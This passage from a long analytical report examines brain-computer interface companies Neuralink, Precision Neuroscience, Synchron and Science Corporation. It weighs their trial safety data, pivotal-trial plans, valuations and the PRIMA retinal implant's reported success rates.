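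At that rate, Neuralink's participants would have had about one serious event in the 2,000 days they had accumulated by late 2025, so having none is unremarkable. Even if the total had doubled by January, BrainGate's rate would mean two expected events, and there would be about a one in seven chance of seeing none with a device that was no safer. The record is encouraging but is not yet enough to show that the N1 is safer than the Utah array.

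Neuralink's implant will probably cause fewer minor problems than BrainGate's, because it has no connector through the skin. Of BrainGate's 68 device-related events, 35 were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or the connector.

Neuralink's claim of no serious device-related events is also narrower than it may sound. Xing and colleagues separate clinical harm from tissue changes, technical faults and the consequences of losing a function that someone relies on. The company's count of serious events stayed at zero even though Arbaugh's threads came out and his control collapsed for a time. The claim is also limited to "device-related" events. The registry entry for PRIME, Neuralink's first trial, which the website Syfrah reproduces, lists procedure-related events separately. Two BrainGate participants, for example, had seizures four days after surgery when their preventive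 medication was missing or interrupted.

Durability will take longer to judge. Neuralink's tests in hot, reactive salt water suggest that the implant could last the equivalent of about ten years, but nobody has had one for three years yet. A study cited by Xing and colleagues found damage to the electrode materials in ten older arrays that surgeons had removed from three people after 956 to 2,130 days. Arbaugh passed 1,000 days with his implant in late 2026, but its threads use different materials from those arrays, so the finding does not directly apply to them.

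Outside scientists have had little patient-level data to check. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* reported that the company had sent a paper on its first three participants to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Neuralink's list of updates, which runs to late October 2026, includes no such publication, although it links to conference data on speech.

A single bad outcome could also stop the programme. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the rival implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief that regulators can put a company on hold if something serious happens. He cited pacemakers that the FDA had taken off the market because of problems with their leads.

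### LINK, the pivotal trial

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink said that the FDA had allowed it to start a pivotal trial called LINK, and by early December the trial was recruiting. People with ALS may be eligible. The announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the study. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that the trial will test safety and effectiveness in people with severe paralysis from ALS and follow them for 24 months after surgery. AiSeek is a news aggregator, so the 24-month figure is less certain than if it came from a trial registry.

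If the figure is right, no participant can complete the study before the end of 2028. The FDA might accept an application based on earlier results, but a company that needs two years of data from every participant would probably wait until 2029 or later to apply.

Neuralink described LINK as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. That claim is wrong if the definition of a BCI includes devices like NeuroPace's responsive neurostimulator, which records brain activity and delivers a pulse when it detects a seizure. The neurostimulator went through a US pivotal trial before the FDA approved it in 2013.

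The company's claim is much more plausible for devices that turn an intended movement into a command. Xing and colleagues cite a review that found 28 long-term BCI trials worldwide from 1998 to 2023, with 67 implanted participants in total. That is an average of fewer than three people per trial, far too few for a pivotal study. A competitor could have started a pivotal study since then, but the news reports of LINK repeat the claim without naming one.

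A benefit may be easier to demonstrate in people with ALS who are losing both movement and speech, because they have fewer alternatives than someone with a spinal injury who can still talk to a computer. But ALS keeps progressing, so some participants may die or become too ill to use the device before the two years are over, and researchers will have to tell whether a decline in performance comes from the implant or the illness. A trial limited to ALS might also lead to permission to sell the device only for ALS, a much smaller group than the 180,000 Americans with quadriplegia whom Neuralink describes as its potential users.

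The FDA will also want evidence that the LINK implant improves patients' lives, which bits per second do not measure. The field has little practice in collecting such evidence. Of 112 studies of BCIs for movement, only 17.9%, or about 20, assessed clinical outcomes. In September 2026 Neuralink publicised a workshop summary on how to choose outcome measures for pivotal trials.

### Speech, robotic arms and vision

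Neuralink is testing the same implant for other uses. In CONVOY, a feasibility trial that Neuralink announced in November 2024, a participant with a spinal injury has controlled a robotic arm. VOICE, an early feasibility study of speech, covers conditions including stroke, ALS and spinal cord injury, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Tesla North reports that the goal is 140 words a minute, close to the speed of ordinary conversation.

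In September 2026, Neuralink showed its system turning a participant's imagined speech into audible words in the voice he had before his illness (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*). The company shared early data at an ALS meeting the following month. The demonstration shows that the decoding can work, but it gives little information about how often the words are wrong or how the system performs in an unscripted conversation.

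The vision programme, Blindsight, would stimulate neurons rather than record from them. Electrodes in the visual cortex would produce patterns of light, initially at low resolution, for people who are completely blind. The FDA gave Breakthrough Device Designation to Blindsight in September 2024 and to the speech implant in May 2025. The designation can speed up the FDA's review, but it does not permit sales and is not a finding that the device works.

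Blindsight also raises the question of whether long-term electrical stimulation of the brain is safe, which Telepathy does not. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received stimulation in the part of the cortex that handles touch, over 2 to 10 years. In total, they felt 53 brief sensations that continued after the pulses stopped. The longest lasted nine and a half minutes, none was painful, and none needed treatment. The current needed to produce a sensation rose slightly each year. These results are reassuring, but the participants received only 623 hours of stimulation in total, all in closely monitored sessions. A visual implant would have to stimulate a different area for much of the day, and according to the review, the same limits can't be assumed to be safe there.

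### Musk's timetable

Musk said in mid-2024 that more than 1,000 people could have Neuralink implants in 2026, according to Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026*. By late November the company had a little over 30 participants. It had added nine in the few months before January, then about one a month between January and November, a rate at which reaching 1,000 would take about 80 years.

The target was out of reach mainly because regulators limit how many people can receive an experimental device, and feasibility trials are small. Manufacturing had little to do with it. The British trial had permission for up to seven participants. All seven have received implants, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. To approach 1,000, Neuralink needs either a very large trial or permission to sell its device.

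Musk's earlier predictions also proved optimistic. From 2019 he predicted at least four times that human trials would begin soon, but Neuralink did not apply to the FDA until early 2022 and performed its first human implant in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* reported that in January 2026 he promised a new implant with three times the capability by late that year. Neuralink's updates through October mention neither that device nor a first Blindsight patient.

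The company has met other goals, usually later than Musk first suggested. It has expanded to Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, begun testing its implant for speech, and reached a pivotal trial less than three years after its first human implant. Inserting electrodes through the dura was still a goal when Zou and colleagues described it in November 2025, and Neuralink did it seven months later. These steps are a better basis for investors to judge the company than Musk's forecasts.

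### Criticism of the animal experiments

Musk's push for speed also led to complaints about animal welfare. Reuters reported in December 2022 that the company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, and that some employees blamed a rushed schedule for unnecessary suffering and deaths. The total alone does not prove mistreatment, since researchers routinely kill test animals to examine their tissue. The complaint about haste is more serious, because botched operations harm animals and teach researchers less. The company was still facing US investigations into its handling of animals when the FDA allowed the first human trial in 2023, according to Levy in *Elon Musk's brain chip startup wins FDA approval for human trials*.

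Neuralink had defended its treatment of animals in February 2022, ten months before the Reuters report, saying that its team respects and honours them. It then published posts on housing and on using fewer animals in November 2022, and on enrichment and its animal-care committee in 2023. According to Fortune (2024), Musk said the company had chosen monkeys that were already close to death for its early implants, and he called its new primate facility in California "paradise". Bloomberg Businessweek described the facility as spacious, with toys and televisions. Good housing does not rebut the allegation that surgery was rushed, and the choice of dying monkeys could explain only the early deaths.

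### What investors have paid

Neuralink announced funding rounds of $205 million in July 2021, $280 million in August 2023 and $650 million in June 2025. Founders Fund led the 2023 round. Neuralink said it would use the 2025 money, a Series E, to expand access for patients and develop the technology further. That round reportedly valued the company at about $9 billion. At that valuation, investors in the round would have received about 7% of the shares.

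Oman invested in Neuralink in May 2026. PL Neuro lists no Neuralink funding round that year, so it is unclear whether Oman bought new shares from the company, which would have given Neuralink more money for trials, or existing shares from another holder.

In mid-2026, existing Neuralink shares sold at prices that implied a valuation of $29 billion to $42 billion, according to Business Insider, which cited Caplight, a firm that tracks trading in private companies. That is three to nearly five times the price a year earlier. The lower figure is more than six times the total that PL Neuro's 31 companies have raised.

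Such prices are weak evidence of what Neuralink is worth. A private company's shares trade rarely and often in small amounts, and buyers usually see far less of its finances than an investor who leads a funding round. If few employees want or are allowed to sell, a few eager buyers can push the price above what a larger sale would bring. The spread between $29 billion and $42 billion also suggests that there was no settled market price.

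Part of the increase may reflect demand for anything connected with Musk. Anyone could buy shares in SpaceX, his rocket company, after it listed on the stock market, but Neuralink was one of the few Musk companies still privately held. The timing supports this explanation, because between June 2025 and mid-2026 Neuralink gained participants and started testing speech, but it had nothing on sale and the FDA had not yet allowed the pivotal trial.

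Still, Musk's name cannot explain everything, since other BCI companies also attracted far more money in 2026 than in 2025, and some buyers may have correctly expected LINK. Comparing Neuralink's share price with those of similar companies unconnected to Musk would best separate the two influences, but those companies' shares trade even less often.

Neuralink's $9 billion valuation came to $50,000 for every American with quadriplegia, using the company's figure of 180,000 people. At $29 billion it was about $161,000 per person, and at $42 billion about $233,000. To justify those valuations from this group alone, Neuralink would need to earn an average profit of that much per person, in today's money, including the many who will never want brain surgery. Investors at the higher valuations were therefore probably counting on sales abroad, on implants for speech and vision, or on Musk's longer-term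 idea that healthy people will want implants to keep pace with AI.

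## Precision Neuroscience and Synchron: electrodes that do not pierce the brain

Unlike Neuralink, Precision Neuroscience and Synchron accept a weaker signal to leave brain tissue intact. Precision lays a film of electrodes on the brain's surface, and Synchron's electrodes sit on a stent inside a vein beside the motor cortex. Together, the two companies raised $450 million from November 2025 to September 2026, although neither can yet sell a device for long-term use.

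### A film on the brain's surface

Precision calls its film Layer 7 because it rests on top of the cortex's six layers of cells like a seventh. The film is about the size of a postage stamp and has 1,024 electrodes. Most of them are 0.05 millimetres wide and sit 0.4 millimetres apart, according to the company's letters to its reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*.

Precision's researchers chose these dimensions after testing an earlier film with 529 electrodes of several sizes. Smaller electrodes picked up more high-frequency detail that neighbouring electrodes did not, but they were harder to manufacture consistently. Electrodes placed closer together recorded more similar signals, so each extra electrode added less information.

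A surgeon cuts a narrow slit in the skull, instead of removing a disc of bone, and slides the film through the slit and beneath the dura. The electrodes only rest on the cortex, so the surgeon can move the film if its first position is poor. Moving a Utah array would take a second operation and a new array.

Surgeons can also lay several films side by side. Precision Neuroscience (2025) reported that they had placed up to four on one patient's brain, covering about 8 square centimetres with more than 4,000 electrodes. That is about 50 times the area of a single Utah array. In the multi-film case that the company described to the journal, surgeons placed the films during open surgery for a tumour, not through a slit.

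### What the 2025 study found

The strongest results in Precision's main study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in October 2025, come from pigs. The researchers stimulated eight places on the snouts of four pigs and trained a decoder to identify the stimulated place from the brain activity under the film. They trained it during the operation on 10 to 30 minutes of data, then tested it on new recordings. According to the revision letters, it was right 93% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance.

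With eight places, the decoder could exceed 95% accuracy using only a quarter of the electrodes, so the task was too easy to test such a dense film. The researchers therefore raised the number of places to 14, 24 and 30 in three animals. On these harder versions, the decoder did best with all 1,024 electrodes, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off. This is good evidence that packing electrodes closely on the surface is worthwhile, at least for some tasks.

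But a BCI for paralysed people has to read intended movement, which is harder than reading a touch, because the experimenters knew exactly when and where they were stimulating the snout. In the first draft of the paper, a decoder distinguished head and limb movements in freely walking pigs with 68% accuracy, where chance was 33%. The researchers explained that the pigs were untrained and that the decoder had only 127 examples of each movement to learn from, and they moved the result to the supplement.

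The human results were even more limited. The first five patients were having brain surgery for other reasons, and the researchers recorded less than four minutes of speech from each. They decoded only the moment when a patient started to speak, not the words. One reviewer objected to calling this speech decoding and suggested that the film might have picked up a general change in alertness. Benjamin Rapoport, Precision's co-founder and chief science officer, replied that the aim was to show feasibility. He wrote in November 2024 that the team had recorded from 26 patients and decoded individual words and fine hand movements, and that it would describe these results in later papers.

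The company's press release claimed more than the study's data support. Its headline announced a BCI "achieved without open surgery", and Rapoport said the paper showed that high-quality signals were possible without opening the skull. But surgeons had placed the film in the first patients through ordinary craniotomies, which temporarily remove part of the skull. The researchers had demonstrated the full slit technique only in pigs and human cadavers. Rapoport told the journal that surgeons had since used the slit tools in a series of awake patients, but the study did not include those results.

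The study also included a safety test in 16 minipigs. Each carried either two Layer 7 films or two standard surface strips for 7 or 42 days, and an independent pathologist then examined the brains. The tissue reacted similarly to both devices, with slightly less inflammation around the film after 42 days. The researchers could gently pull the film out after clearing away a little new tissue around it.

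That is encouraging for a device that Precision wants to be removable, but the test did not measure whether the films still recorded well after several weeks. The study also did not cover a complete wireless implant, which a paralysed person would need to use the film at home. Precision told the journal it was developing one.

### What the 30-day clearance allows

The FDA granted 510(k) clearance to Layer 7 in April 2025 for up to 30 days of use. Surgeons already place electrodes on the brain's surface to map its functions or find the source of seizures, so Precision presumably had an existing device to compare with its own. The clearance lets patients keep the film in place for days or weeks after an operation instead of a few hours. In October 2025 the company said that these patients were trying typing, playing video games and controlling robotic devices with the film in studies at six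 US medical centres.

The clearance does not let Precision sell a permanent implant to someone with paralysis. Precision needs long-term trials for that, and in July 2026 it was still preparing its first long-term study (Precision Neuroscience, 2026). The 30-day version could earn some money from hospitals that use it for brain mapping, but investors usually have a different market in mind when they value BCI companies.

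Practical Patient Care reported that Precision had 27 patients when the company raised money in December 2024. Precision itself counted more than 50 by October 2025 and almost 100 by July 2026, so BCI Intel's estimate of more than 100 in March 2026 was slightly too high. Adding Precision's July figure to the roughly 100 people with long-term implants gives just under 200, which fits the Financial Times count better.

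Precision argues that these brief recordings are valuable in themselves. When the company released its preprint on 70 patients in October 2026, Rapoport called a whole-brain interface "more fundamentally, a data milestone" than a hardware one, Nexithon Technologies reported. The preprint describes an atlas that covers the brain's functions, though not every part of its anatomy.

This argument suits Precision, which has many patients but little time with each. Neuralink has trained software on 50,000 hours of recordings, while Precision's atlas contains a little over 180 hours. Precision's data come from more people and more regions of the brain, which should help a decoder work despite differences between users. But the data are of little use for studying how one person's signals change over months, which a long-term user's decoder has to handle.

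### Bill Ackman's investment

Precision announced its $250 million Series D on 24 September 2026. Bill Ackman's investment company Pershing Square, the Ackman Oxman Institute and an unnamed life sciences fund led the round. According to Dina, who cites the New York Times, Pershing Square and the institute together contributed $42.5 million, or 17% of the total, so headlines about Ackman's backing can wrongly suggest that he funded most of the round.

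The New York Times put Precision's valuation at just over $1 billion. Forge, a platform for trading shares in private companies, lists it as $1.03 billion including the new money, at $7.20 a share. On those figures, investors valued the company at about $780 million before the round and received about 24% of it. Ackman's side received about 4%.

Ackman and his wife, the designer Neri Oxman, are setting up the institute in Manhattan to study the brain. Fortune (2026) reported in August that they were giving it roughly $400 million in Pershing Square stock and planned another gift at least as large. A month earlier, his foundation had bought a 400,000-square-foot building for $190 million. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that a recent family ordeal had inspired the project, which will cover subjects from rehabilitation to longevity.

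Precision was the institute's first investment. Ackman told the New York Times that Precision's less invasive approach was part of what attracted him. In the company's announcement, he said that his family had learned "the brain can recover from even catastrophic injury" and that doctors could do far more for people living with neurological injuries.

His reasons explain his interest in the brain better than his choice of Layer 7. The film reads signals that no longer reach the muscles and sends them to a computer, but it does not help an injured brain or spinal cord recover. Precision may later use it to stimulate the brain. In the 2025 study, researchers changed cortical activity in pigs that way, but they told the journal that they did not yet know the medical significance.

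The decisions of returning investors are more informative, since they had longer to watch Precision's progress. B Capital and the Duquesne Family Office, which manages Stanley Druckenmiller's money, both joined the 2026 round after investing in the $102 million round that Precision Neuroscience (2024) announced. ARK Invest also took part, but it owns shares in Neuralink too, so it may just be spreading its money across competing designs.

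Precision says an estimated 315,000 Americans have the conditions it wants to treat first: ALS, spinal cord injury and brainstem stroke. Its valuation comes to about $3,300 per patient, compared with about $29,000 for Neuralink, using the same patient count and Neuralink's 2025 valuation of $9 billion. The lower valuation makes sense for a company with no long-term users, and it means Precision has to win far less of the market to repay its investors.

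In October 2026 Precision hired Konstantinos Alataris as president and Katherine Neuenfeldt to help bring its device to market, according to The Biotech Times' *Precision Neuroscience appoints Nevro founder Alataris as president* (2026). Alataris founded Nevro, which makes spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain, so he has experience with an implant that needed the support of regulators, surgeons and insurers. Precision still has to run the trials first.

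### A stent in a vein

Synchron avoids opening the skull. Its Stentrode is adapted from the stent, a mesh tube that holds blood vessels open. The version that Chetty and colleagues tested has 16 platinum electrodes on a frame of nitinol, a springy alloy of nickel and titanium.

A doctor inserts a catheter into the jugular vein in the neck and uses X-ray images to guide it to the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs along the top of the brain between its two halves. The doctor releases the stent there, and it expands against the vein wall. A lead runs down through the jugular vein to a receiver under the skin below the collarbone. To use the system, the patient or a carer places a second unit on the skin over the receiver, and the two devices communicate by infrared light.

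Synchron's founder and chief executive, Tom Oxley, calls this a "non-surgical" BCI, although doctors still have to make a pocket in the chest for the receiver. Many hospitals already have specialists who place stents and leads through blood vessels, so Synchron may find enough doctors more easily than a company that needs neurosurgeons.

In sheep, the lining of the vein grew over the stent within six days, according to the review *Over the Horizon*. This growth anchors the electrodes. Neuralink had to solve the problem of keeping its threads in place after its first participant's threads slipped out. The growth presumably also makes the Stentrode much harder to remove than Precision's film.

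The route limits where the electrodes can go. The part of the motor cortex nearest this vein mostly controls the legs, which helps explain why participants often trigger a command by trying to move an ankle. A surgeon can place Layer 7 directly over the hand area, which lies further down the side of the brain, but a stent has to stay where the vein is wide enough.

The Stentrode also collects far less data. Its 16 electrodes, each sampled 2,000 times a second, produce 32,000 readings per second, compared with about 7.7 million from T15's Utah arrays. An electrode in a vein is too far from neurons to detect single spikes, so faster sampling would add little.

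### What ten patients could do

The Australian trial, SWITCH, published in 2023, tested the Stentrode in four people with ALS and severe weakness in both arms. According to *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing*, a 2026 review, no serious adverse events occurred in the 12 months after the procedure. No clots formed, no veins became blocked and the device did not move significantly. These were the main worries about leaving a stent in a vein that drains the brain.

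Four people are too few to show that placing electrodes in a vein is safer than placing them in the brain. At BrainGate's rate of serious device-related events, there would be about an even chance that none of four people followed for a year would have one. A clot could also form years later, and patients with stents generally take anti-clotting drugs, which increase the risk of bleeding.

The researchers could distinguish five to seven attempted movements in each participant. Participants combined the implant with an eye tracker to send e-mails and texts and to manage their money, moving the cursor with their eyes and clicking with the implant. The separate click is useful because eye trackers often select whatever the user looks at for long enough, which can lead to accidental choices. But these results do not show that a Stentrode can steer a cursor the way T15's implant does.

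The American trial, COMMAND, had six participants, which brings Synchron's total to ten. The first two were men aged 67 and 73 with advanced ALS. They depended on ventilators and could not speak, but could use an eye tracker, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*. Synchron announced in 2024 that the trial had met its main safety goal: no participant had died or become permanently more disabled because of the device within a year. A trial can meet that goal even if a patient has a serious complication and recovers, so meeting it is a weaker result than the absence of serious events in SWITCH.

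Synchron was the first company to adopt Apple's BCI protocol, as Chowdhry reported in *Synchron* (2025). The protocol connects a brain signal to Switch Control, an accessibility feature of the iPhone, iPad and Vision Pro headset. Switch Control can highlight items on the screen one after another until the user presses a button, and the Stentrode replaces the button.

This suits the Stentrode well because a person can operate an entire phone with a single reliable command. Selection is slow, since the user has to wait for the right item. The arrangement also saves Synchron from building its own software for every app. Apple was not among the investors named in Synchron's latest round.

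### Synchron's money and its delayed timetable

Double Point Ventures led that round, a $200 million Series D in November 2025. Earlier investors, including Khosla Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Bezos Expeditions, invested again. New investors included the Qatar Investment Authority, Australia's National Reconstruction Fund and IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Protocol Labs also invested, which is another possible conflict of interest for PL Neuro because its funding index covers Synchron.

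Synchron said it would spend the money on pivotal trials, preparations for sales, AI models to decode brain signals, and a new implant with many more channels. Oxley described the new device as a "whole-brain interface" that doctors would also deliver by catheter. The plan suggests that Synchron does not expect 16 electrodes to be enough for everything it wants to do. The company is now paying for two devices at once, and trial results from the first will only partly apply to the second.

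Synchron's pivotal trial is late by the company's early estimates. The company got permission for its US feasibility trial in July 2021, nearly two years before Neuralink. McBride reported in *Competitor to Elon Musk's Neuralink beats it to FDA trial* (2021) that J Mocco, then Synchron's chief medical officer, thought a device could be on sale in about three to five years. The later end of that range was July 2026.

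In June 2026 Synchron was still preparing its pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). It planned to use the results to apply for premarket approval. Neuralink says its LINK trial is the first US pivotal trial of a device of this kind. If so, Synchron had lost its lead by November.

Synchron's simpler device could still reach the market first if its trial is shorter or easier to enroll. Its implantation does not require opening the skull, which may appeal to patients who would refuse brain surgery. To win approval, though, Synchron will probably have to show that the Stentrode offers a benefit people cannot get from an eye tracker or another external switch.

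### Is a weaker signal good enough?

Some experts told the New York Times that electrodes placed inside the brain could be more accurate because they have access to single neurons. Utah arrays, which penetrate the brain, can record single neurons, while standard surface electrodes are poorly suited to doing so, according to *Historical perspectives, challenges, and future directions of implantable brain-computer interfaces*. The same review notes that a few unusually flexible surface films have also recorded them.

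Penetrating electrodes are clearly ahead on performance, judging by what people have done with the implants, which is better evidence than what the electrodes can detect. T15 has used his implant at home to control a cursor and to speak, and Neuralink's participants have scored higher on cursor control. Precision's 2025 study went no further in humans than detecting the start of speech. Synchron's participants have used their implants for longer, but only for a small set of commands.

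The best evidence for surface electrodes comes from Edward Chang's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which reported in 2023 that it had decoded speech with a large vocabulary from a surface array. Rapoport cited the research in his letters because the decoder had worked for months without recalibration, while a leading speech decoder that used penetrating electrodes needed recalibrating within days. Signals from the brain's surface therefore carry enough information to decode speech, and they may be steadier than signals from penetrating electrodes.

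One of Precision's reviewers cited the same research to question what Layer 7's denser film would add, since Chang's array had its electrodes much further apart. The pig experiments with up to 30 places on the snout partly answer this objection, because accuracy kept rising with the number of electrodes. Another academic group also thinks that surface devices need more channels. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) describes the group's flexible implant, which is 0.05 millimetres thick and has the electronics built in. But nobody has yet shown that a denser film lets a paralysed person type faster or speak more clearly.

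The advantage in stability is also smaller than when Rapoport wrote his letters, because T15's newer cursor decoder needs much less recalibration, as do Neuralink's decoders, according to the company. If software can correct for drift this well, companies have less reason to give up recording single neurons for a steadier signal.

The evidence for recording from a vein is weaker than the evidence for recording from the brain's surface. In sheep, a Stentrode's signal was about as detailed after three weeks as signals from arrays above and below the dura, according to *Over the Horizon*. But those arrays were conventional, and the result depended on how close the vein was to the target. In one man, the Stentrode showed only a partial advantage over scalp recordings. *Advances in Neuromodulation and Digital Brain–Spinal Cord Interfaces for Spinal Cord Injury* questions whether this moderate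 performance justifies the risk of clots and the need for blood-thinning drugs.

A limited signal can be enough for a simple task. The implant that China approved in March 2026 records from outside the dura, so at least one regulator has accepted a weaker signal in exchange for not piercing the brain, for a particular use. A person with advanced ALS who is losing control of their eyes might value one dependable click more than a fast cursor that requires brain surgery, but a click would do little for someone who wants to speak again.

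The safety argument is less settled than the companies suggest. Everyone agrees that penetrating electrodes damage some tissue. Rapoport cited studies of arrays removed from patients or examined after death to argue that the damage grows with the number of electrodes, but he acknowledged that people tolerate several hundred Utah array electrodes well. His argument is therefore strongest for future devices with thousands of needles. It may apply less to Neuralink's thin, flexible threads, which those studies did not cover.

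The sceptical reviewer wrote that there was "no evidence currently" that long-term surface recording was safer than recording from inside the brain. Rapoport replied that the paper did not aim to compare the clinical safety of different electrodes. The reviewer was unavailable to assess the revised paper, and the two others were satisfied with it. One of them, the neurosurgeon Kai Miller, had from the start called the film an extremely important advance.

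An October 2026 review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reaches a similar conclusion about implants inside the brain, on its surface and in its veins. The designs cannot be ranked because the studies are too small, count time with an implant in different ways and follow too few people for long enough. The review advises against treating any of them as generally safe. BrainGate's participants had their arrays for more than two years on average, while Precision's clearance covers use for up to 30 days, so there is more long-term safety evidence for the older, more invasive device.

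John Donoghue, whose laboratory started BrainGate and its work with penetrating arrays, became a scientific adviser to Precision in July 2026. He called its approach one of the most promising he had seen. His opinion carries some weight because he spent decades on the competing design, although he now has a stake in Precision's success. The company's long-term study will provide stronger evidence, especially if it measures paralysed participants' cursor speed on the same grids used with T15 and repeats the measurements for at least a year.

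## Science Corporation: a retinal implant as the first product

Science Corporation already sells an implant for long-term use, while Neuralink, Precision and Synchron cannot yet sell one. The implant, PRIMA, is a chip placed under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. PRIMA sends signals into the nervous system but records nothing, so Science does not have to decode brain activity or correct for drifting signals. Max Hodak co-founded the company in 2021, after four years as Neuralink's president.

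### How PRIMA works

In geographic atrophy, a late stage of AMD, the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina die. People keep their side vision but can no longer read or recognise faces. More than 5 million people worldwide have the condition. Two drugs can slow it, but before PRIMA no approved treatment restored any sight. The nerve cells that normally receive signals from the light-sensitive cells mostly survive, and PRIMA stimulates them directly.

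*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system sends images to the eye. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene. A pocket computer adjusts the contrast and brightness and can magnify the picture up to 12 times. The glasses project the picture into the eye as near-infrared light, which the remaining light-sensitive cells barely detect.

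The chip is 2 millimetres square and 0.03 millimetres thick, with 378 pixels. Each pixel contains two photodiodes, which turn the light into a small electric current. The current flows between an electrode in the middle of the pixel and a mesh around its edge, stimulating nearby nerve cells. Those cells pass the signal through the rest of the retina to the optic nerve. Because the light carries both the picture and the power, the chip needs no battery or cable. The lenses are clear, so the wearer can use their natural side vision at the same time.

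PRIMA users see in black and white, and the size of the implant's pixels limits how much detail they can see. Someone with 20/20 vision can make out a detail one sixtieth of a degree across, which covers nearly 0.005 millimetres of the retina. A PRIMA pixel is 0.1 millimetres wide, about 21 times as wide, so the best expected vision without magnification is around 20/420. The chip is about 20 pixels across and a letter needs about five, so at most three or four letters fit on it at once. This helps explain why Frank Holz, who led the main trial, said that users' reading was "not fast, fluid reading".

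### What the trial found

The main trial, PRIMAvera, enrolled 38 people with geographic atrophy in both eyes at 17 sites in five European countries. Their average age was 79, and vision in the eye that received the chip was no better than 20/320 before surgery. The trial had no control group. Researchers compared each person's sight before and after surgery, and the participants knew they had an implant. Science designed the trial and analysed the data, which a safety monitoring board reviewed. The abstract of *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) lists the company and a research centre at Moorfields as the funders.

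The researchers were able to test 32 participants a year after surgery. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. With the glasses on, participants read an average of 24.5 more letters on an eye chart than before surgery, or about five lines. Individual results ranged from a gain of 59 letters to a loss of 16. With the glasses off, average sight had not changed.

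Participants improved slowly. At six months, 20 of the 35 people tested had gained at least 10 letters, the trial's threshold for a meaningful improvement. By one year, 26 of the 32 tested had. Holz said that learning to use the system well takes months of intensive training.

Participants could zoom in while reading the chart, which makes the average gain hard to interpret. A gain of 24.5 letters means reading print about a third of the size, which a threefold zoom alone could produce. When the researchers turned off the zoom and image processing, participants' vision through the chip averaged 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by the pixels and about as sharp as their existing side vision. The chip therefore gave them sight in a blind area, and magnification let them read smaller letters with it.

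A researcher who works on treatments for vision loss criticized the trial for lacking a control group with the same glasses and training but no chip, which would have shown how much the implant itself contributed. The researcher, who commented anonymously in a *Nature* news report that Scientific American reprinted as *Retinal Implant Allows People with Blindness to Read Again in Small Trial*, suggested that the training and the excitement of receiving a new device might have improved the test results.

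Those effects probably cannot explain everything. Thirty of the 32 participants could see something in the centre of their vision, and motivation alone is unlikely to produce sight whose sharpness so closely matches the size of the chip's pixels. It is less clear how much better PRIMA is than a good magnifier. Holz and colleagues say other aids that enlarge the image typically produce a gain of 12 letters, about half of PRIMA's. That figure comes from other research, so the patients and tests may have differed.

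The benefit to daily life is also uncertain. Of the 32 participants, 22 reported medium or high satisfaction, but a questionnaire about how poor vision affected their lives showed no significant change. The trial was too small to detect a difference reliably, and the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little.

### Complications of the surgery

In the first year, 19 of the 38 participants had at least one serious adverse event, with 26 events in total. The most common were raised eye pressure (six cases) and tears at the edge of the retina (five). The researchers attributed every event to the operation, alone or in combination with the device, and classed 22 of the 26 as mild or moderate. None was life-threatening, and most resolved within two months. Participants who had complications were almost as likely to improve as those who did not.

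The area of dead retina grew by an average of 8.5 square millimetres in the eyes with implants and 2.5 in the participants' other eyes, a difference one and a half times the area of the chip. Holz and colleagues attributed the difference to the surgery, and participants' natural sight did not get worse on average. But the growth needs longer follow-up, because if it stayed faster in the eyes with implants, people could lose some of the side vision they rely on to get around.

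According to Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (2026), natural vision in the treated eye stayed stable over three years, and scans showed no change in the anatomy around the chip. Three additional serious adverse events occurred after the first year.

The average gain had risen to 29 letters, but the researchers could assess the vision of only 18 of the original 38 people. Those who found PRIMA useful may have been more willing to come back for tests, so the rise does not show that a typical participant kept improving. Fourteen people had gained at least 15 letters, which is 78% of those tested, the same share as at one year, but only 37% of everyone who received the chip.

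### What the 80% and 84% count

Press reports and company statements give several success rates for PRIMA, and the figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Gained at least 10 letters after one year | 26 of 32 people tested |
| 80% | The same, with a statistical estimate for the six people not tested | All 38 participants |
| 84% | Could read letters, numbers or words with PRIMA at home | 27 of 32 people, by their own report |

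Even if none of the six missing participants had improved, 68% of participants would have gained 10 letters, above the researchers' benchmark of 50%.

The 84% figure is the weaker evidence because it relies on participants' own reports and does not distinguish between making out a label and reading a book. Twenty-seven people reported reading at home, but only 26 had gained 10 letters on the chart, so at least one person who reported reading had not gained that much.

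The two measures are easy to confuse. In its announcement of the journal paper, Science Corporation wrote that 80% of patients had improved and "were able to read letters, numbers, and words", which combines the result of one measure with the description of the other. Law (2026), in *Science Corporation raises $230m to support retinal BCI implant commercialisation*, reported that 84% "were able to read again". Scientific American understated the average gain, giving it as two lines on the eye chart. Two lines was the minimum for counting as improved, and the average was about five.

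### From Pixium to a $3.5 billion valuation

Daniel Palanker, a physicist at Stanford University, designed PRIMA, and the Paris company Pixium Vision developed it and took it into human trials. Science bought the technology in 2024, when the PRIMAvera trial was already under way. According to Medical Device Network, Hodak said at the time that PRIMA's potential was a strong motive, but also that patients in Pixium's trials "could not be left hanging".

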